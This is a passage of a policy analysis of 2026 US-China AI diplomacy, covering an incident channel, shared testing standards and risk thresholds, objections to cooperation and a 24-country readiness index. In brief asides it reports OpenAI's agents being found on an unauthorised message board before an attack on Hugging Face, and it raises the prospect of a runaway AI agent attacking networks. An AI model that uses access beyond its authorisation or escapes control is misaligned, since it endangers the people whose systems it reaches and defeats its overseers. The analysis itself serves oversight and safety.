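American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before their leaders met in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as candid and constructive. On 25 September, the White House announced a direct channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the dialogue's next high-level exchange, on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, was due by November.

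The two governments describe the dialogue differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's account that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported, and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". If these terms lead American officials to think the dialogue is about the most advanced systems and Chinese officials to think it covers all AI, they may disagree about whether an accident with an ordinary system belongs in the channel.

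In a speech before the leaders met again, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the channel would let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports the plan to share testing methods.

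Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* presents the main result as an agreement that neither country should start a major military operation without a human involved. China's news agency, Xinhua, described Xi's message more broadly, saying he had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

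The military agreement covers a subject that the UN panel may not, but it is a promise about conduct, not an assessment. It would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved a machine's. It is unclear whether officials held a separate technical exchange by November or the leaders' meeting took its place.

A more basic limitation of the incident channel is that a government can pass on only what it knows, and American developers have no general duty to tell the American government about incidents. In the Medicare case, a similar channel with Australia could have saved time only after OpenAI had told the American government, and OpenAI might never have done so.

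### What rivals could measure together

Scientists from the two countries have already agreed on some topics to study. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two Tsinghua University professors, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, served on the planning committee with Yoshua Bengio and several American researchers. The committee wrote a draft, participants commented on it, and the final text aims to cover points of broad consensus. Contributors spoke for themselves, so the text is better evidence of what researchers would accept than of what governments would.

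*The Singapore Consensus* identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing research even with competitors. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. Its examples of these areas include risk thresholds, standards for managing risk, some evaluations and some ways of verifying promises.

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of safety research by the risks of working on them with a rival. They note that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities could reveal sensitive national security information to a partner. The table is ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

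| What the two countries could share | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents | Almost nothing |
| Measurement standards | Which results the other country trusts |
| Risk thresholds | What the other country fears most |
| Test methods | How well the other country can draw out a model's abilities |
| Results for unreleased models | How capable those models are |

Definitions are the easiest place to start. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led study from the World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. The OECD's monitor also covers hazards that have not yet caused harm. A channel that covered only actual harm would have carried no warning when OpenAI found its agents on an unauthorised message board, weeks before the attack on Hugging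 Face. The two governments could test a draft definition on the incidents of 2026 to see whether they agree on which ones warrant a call.

Common measurement standards would reveal little more. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report with Britain two weeks later. This 2.6-point difference probably comes from the set-up and is about a third of the 8-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If results from the same centre can vary this much, American and Chinese results will be hard to compare until both countries report their token limits, settings and margins of error in the same way.

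A shared threshold needs an exact test as well as a principle. For example, the two countries could agree that a model needs extra precautions if it completes the simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts. Kimi K3, with one success, would be below the threshold, and the two best American models, with six and seven, would be above it. But ten attempts are too few to classify models reliably. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach the threshold 15% of the time by luck, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short of it 17% of the time.

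Test methods are more sensitive because a good way to draw out a model's abilities may also help people use it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, a prompt from Z.ai changed the scores by 5–10%. Unlike a prompt for school mathematics, one that improved a model's hacking by as much would not be safe to share.

The two countries could avoid much of this risk by testing public models in harmless subjects. An American and a Chinese team could both run OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and compare their scores and transcripts. CAISI has already done something close to this without formal cooperation. It reproduced the results DeepSeek and Z.ai had published for a set of difficult science questions, to make sure it was running their models correctly. Rival teams can evidently get the same results when they know each other's methods.

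### The case against cooperation, and the replies

Espionage is the most obvious objection. A Chinese evaluator inside an American company could learn how the company trains its models, and the allegations about fraudulent accounts give American officials a reason to suspect this would happen. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American evaluators in Beijing. The risk of espionage is a good argument against exchanging inspectors, and probably against joint work on weapons tests, but a weak one against adopting a common definition of an incident or jointly testing a model that is already public.

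Each side could also disclose selectively, which would make the more honest country look more dangerous, just as it does with companies. A channel for warnings can't prevent this. Tests of public models are less vulnerable to selective disclosure, because each side can repeat the other's work and the two can agree on the list of tests in advance. But these tests don't cover hidden models, and a government might wrongly assume that a rival who cooperates on public models is also being open about the rest.

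Delay would usually help the country that is behind. If the United States had an eight-month lead and waited six months for a joint test while Chinese developers carried on, its lead would shrink to two months. If both waited, the lead would stay the same, but neither could easily tell whether the other had stopped. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met.

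Governments can assess AI models without making developers wait. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and no American company had to stop work. A joint test with China would probably take longer to organise, but developers could continue in the meantime. The objection that assessment causes delay is much stronger against a rule that no one may release a model until both the United States and China have tested it.

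The American government's attitude is harder to answer. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. If no finding could persuade Washington to slow down, a joint finding of danger might achieve little. Washington does not always act on its own tests either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June.

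That order shows that the administration will restrict a model when it sees a threat to national security. A government opposed to a general slowdown might therefore still use evidence about a particular danger, especially if its rival had reached the same conclusion. It would also want to know whether a sudden attack on its networks came from a runaway Chinese AI agent or from the Chinese army, which is a reason to have an incident channel even if neither country slows down.

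### An index of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's study, published in November 2026, also examines how ready 24 countries are to manage frontier AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group is Chinese, and the contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and several European experts, but none of the leading American developers.

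The study assesses 24 countries across six broad dimensions and 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It finds most countries relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. On some indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) have fairly stable arrangements. There are also clear gaps in sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. The writing group warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

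The method is easy to repeat because it uses public information, but it measures only what governments announce. It gives no credit to a country that secretly rehearses its response to an AI attack, and a country may look well prepared because it published a plan it has never tried. In the United States, two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models after the order to stop publishing, but someone studying public documents could easily conclude that the work had declined.

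The cut-off date also excludes the channel that the United States and China announced in September. A later edition could count it, but a channel can exist without working. The two governments could test it by sending an unannounced practice warning and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.
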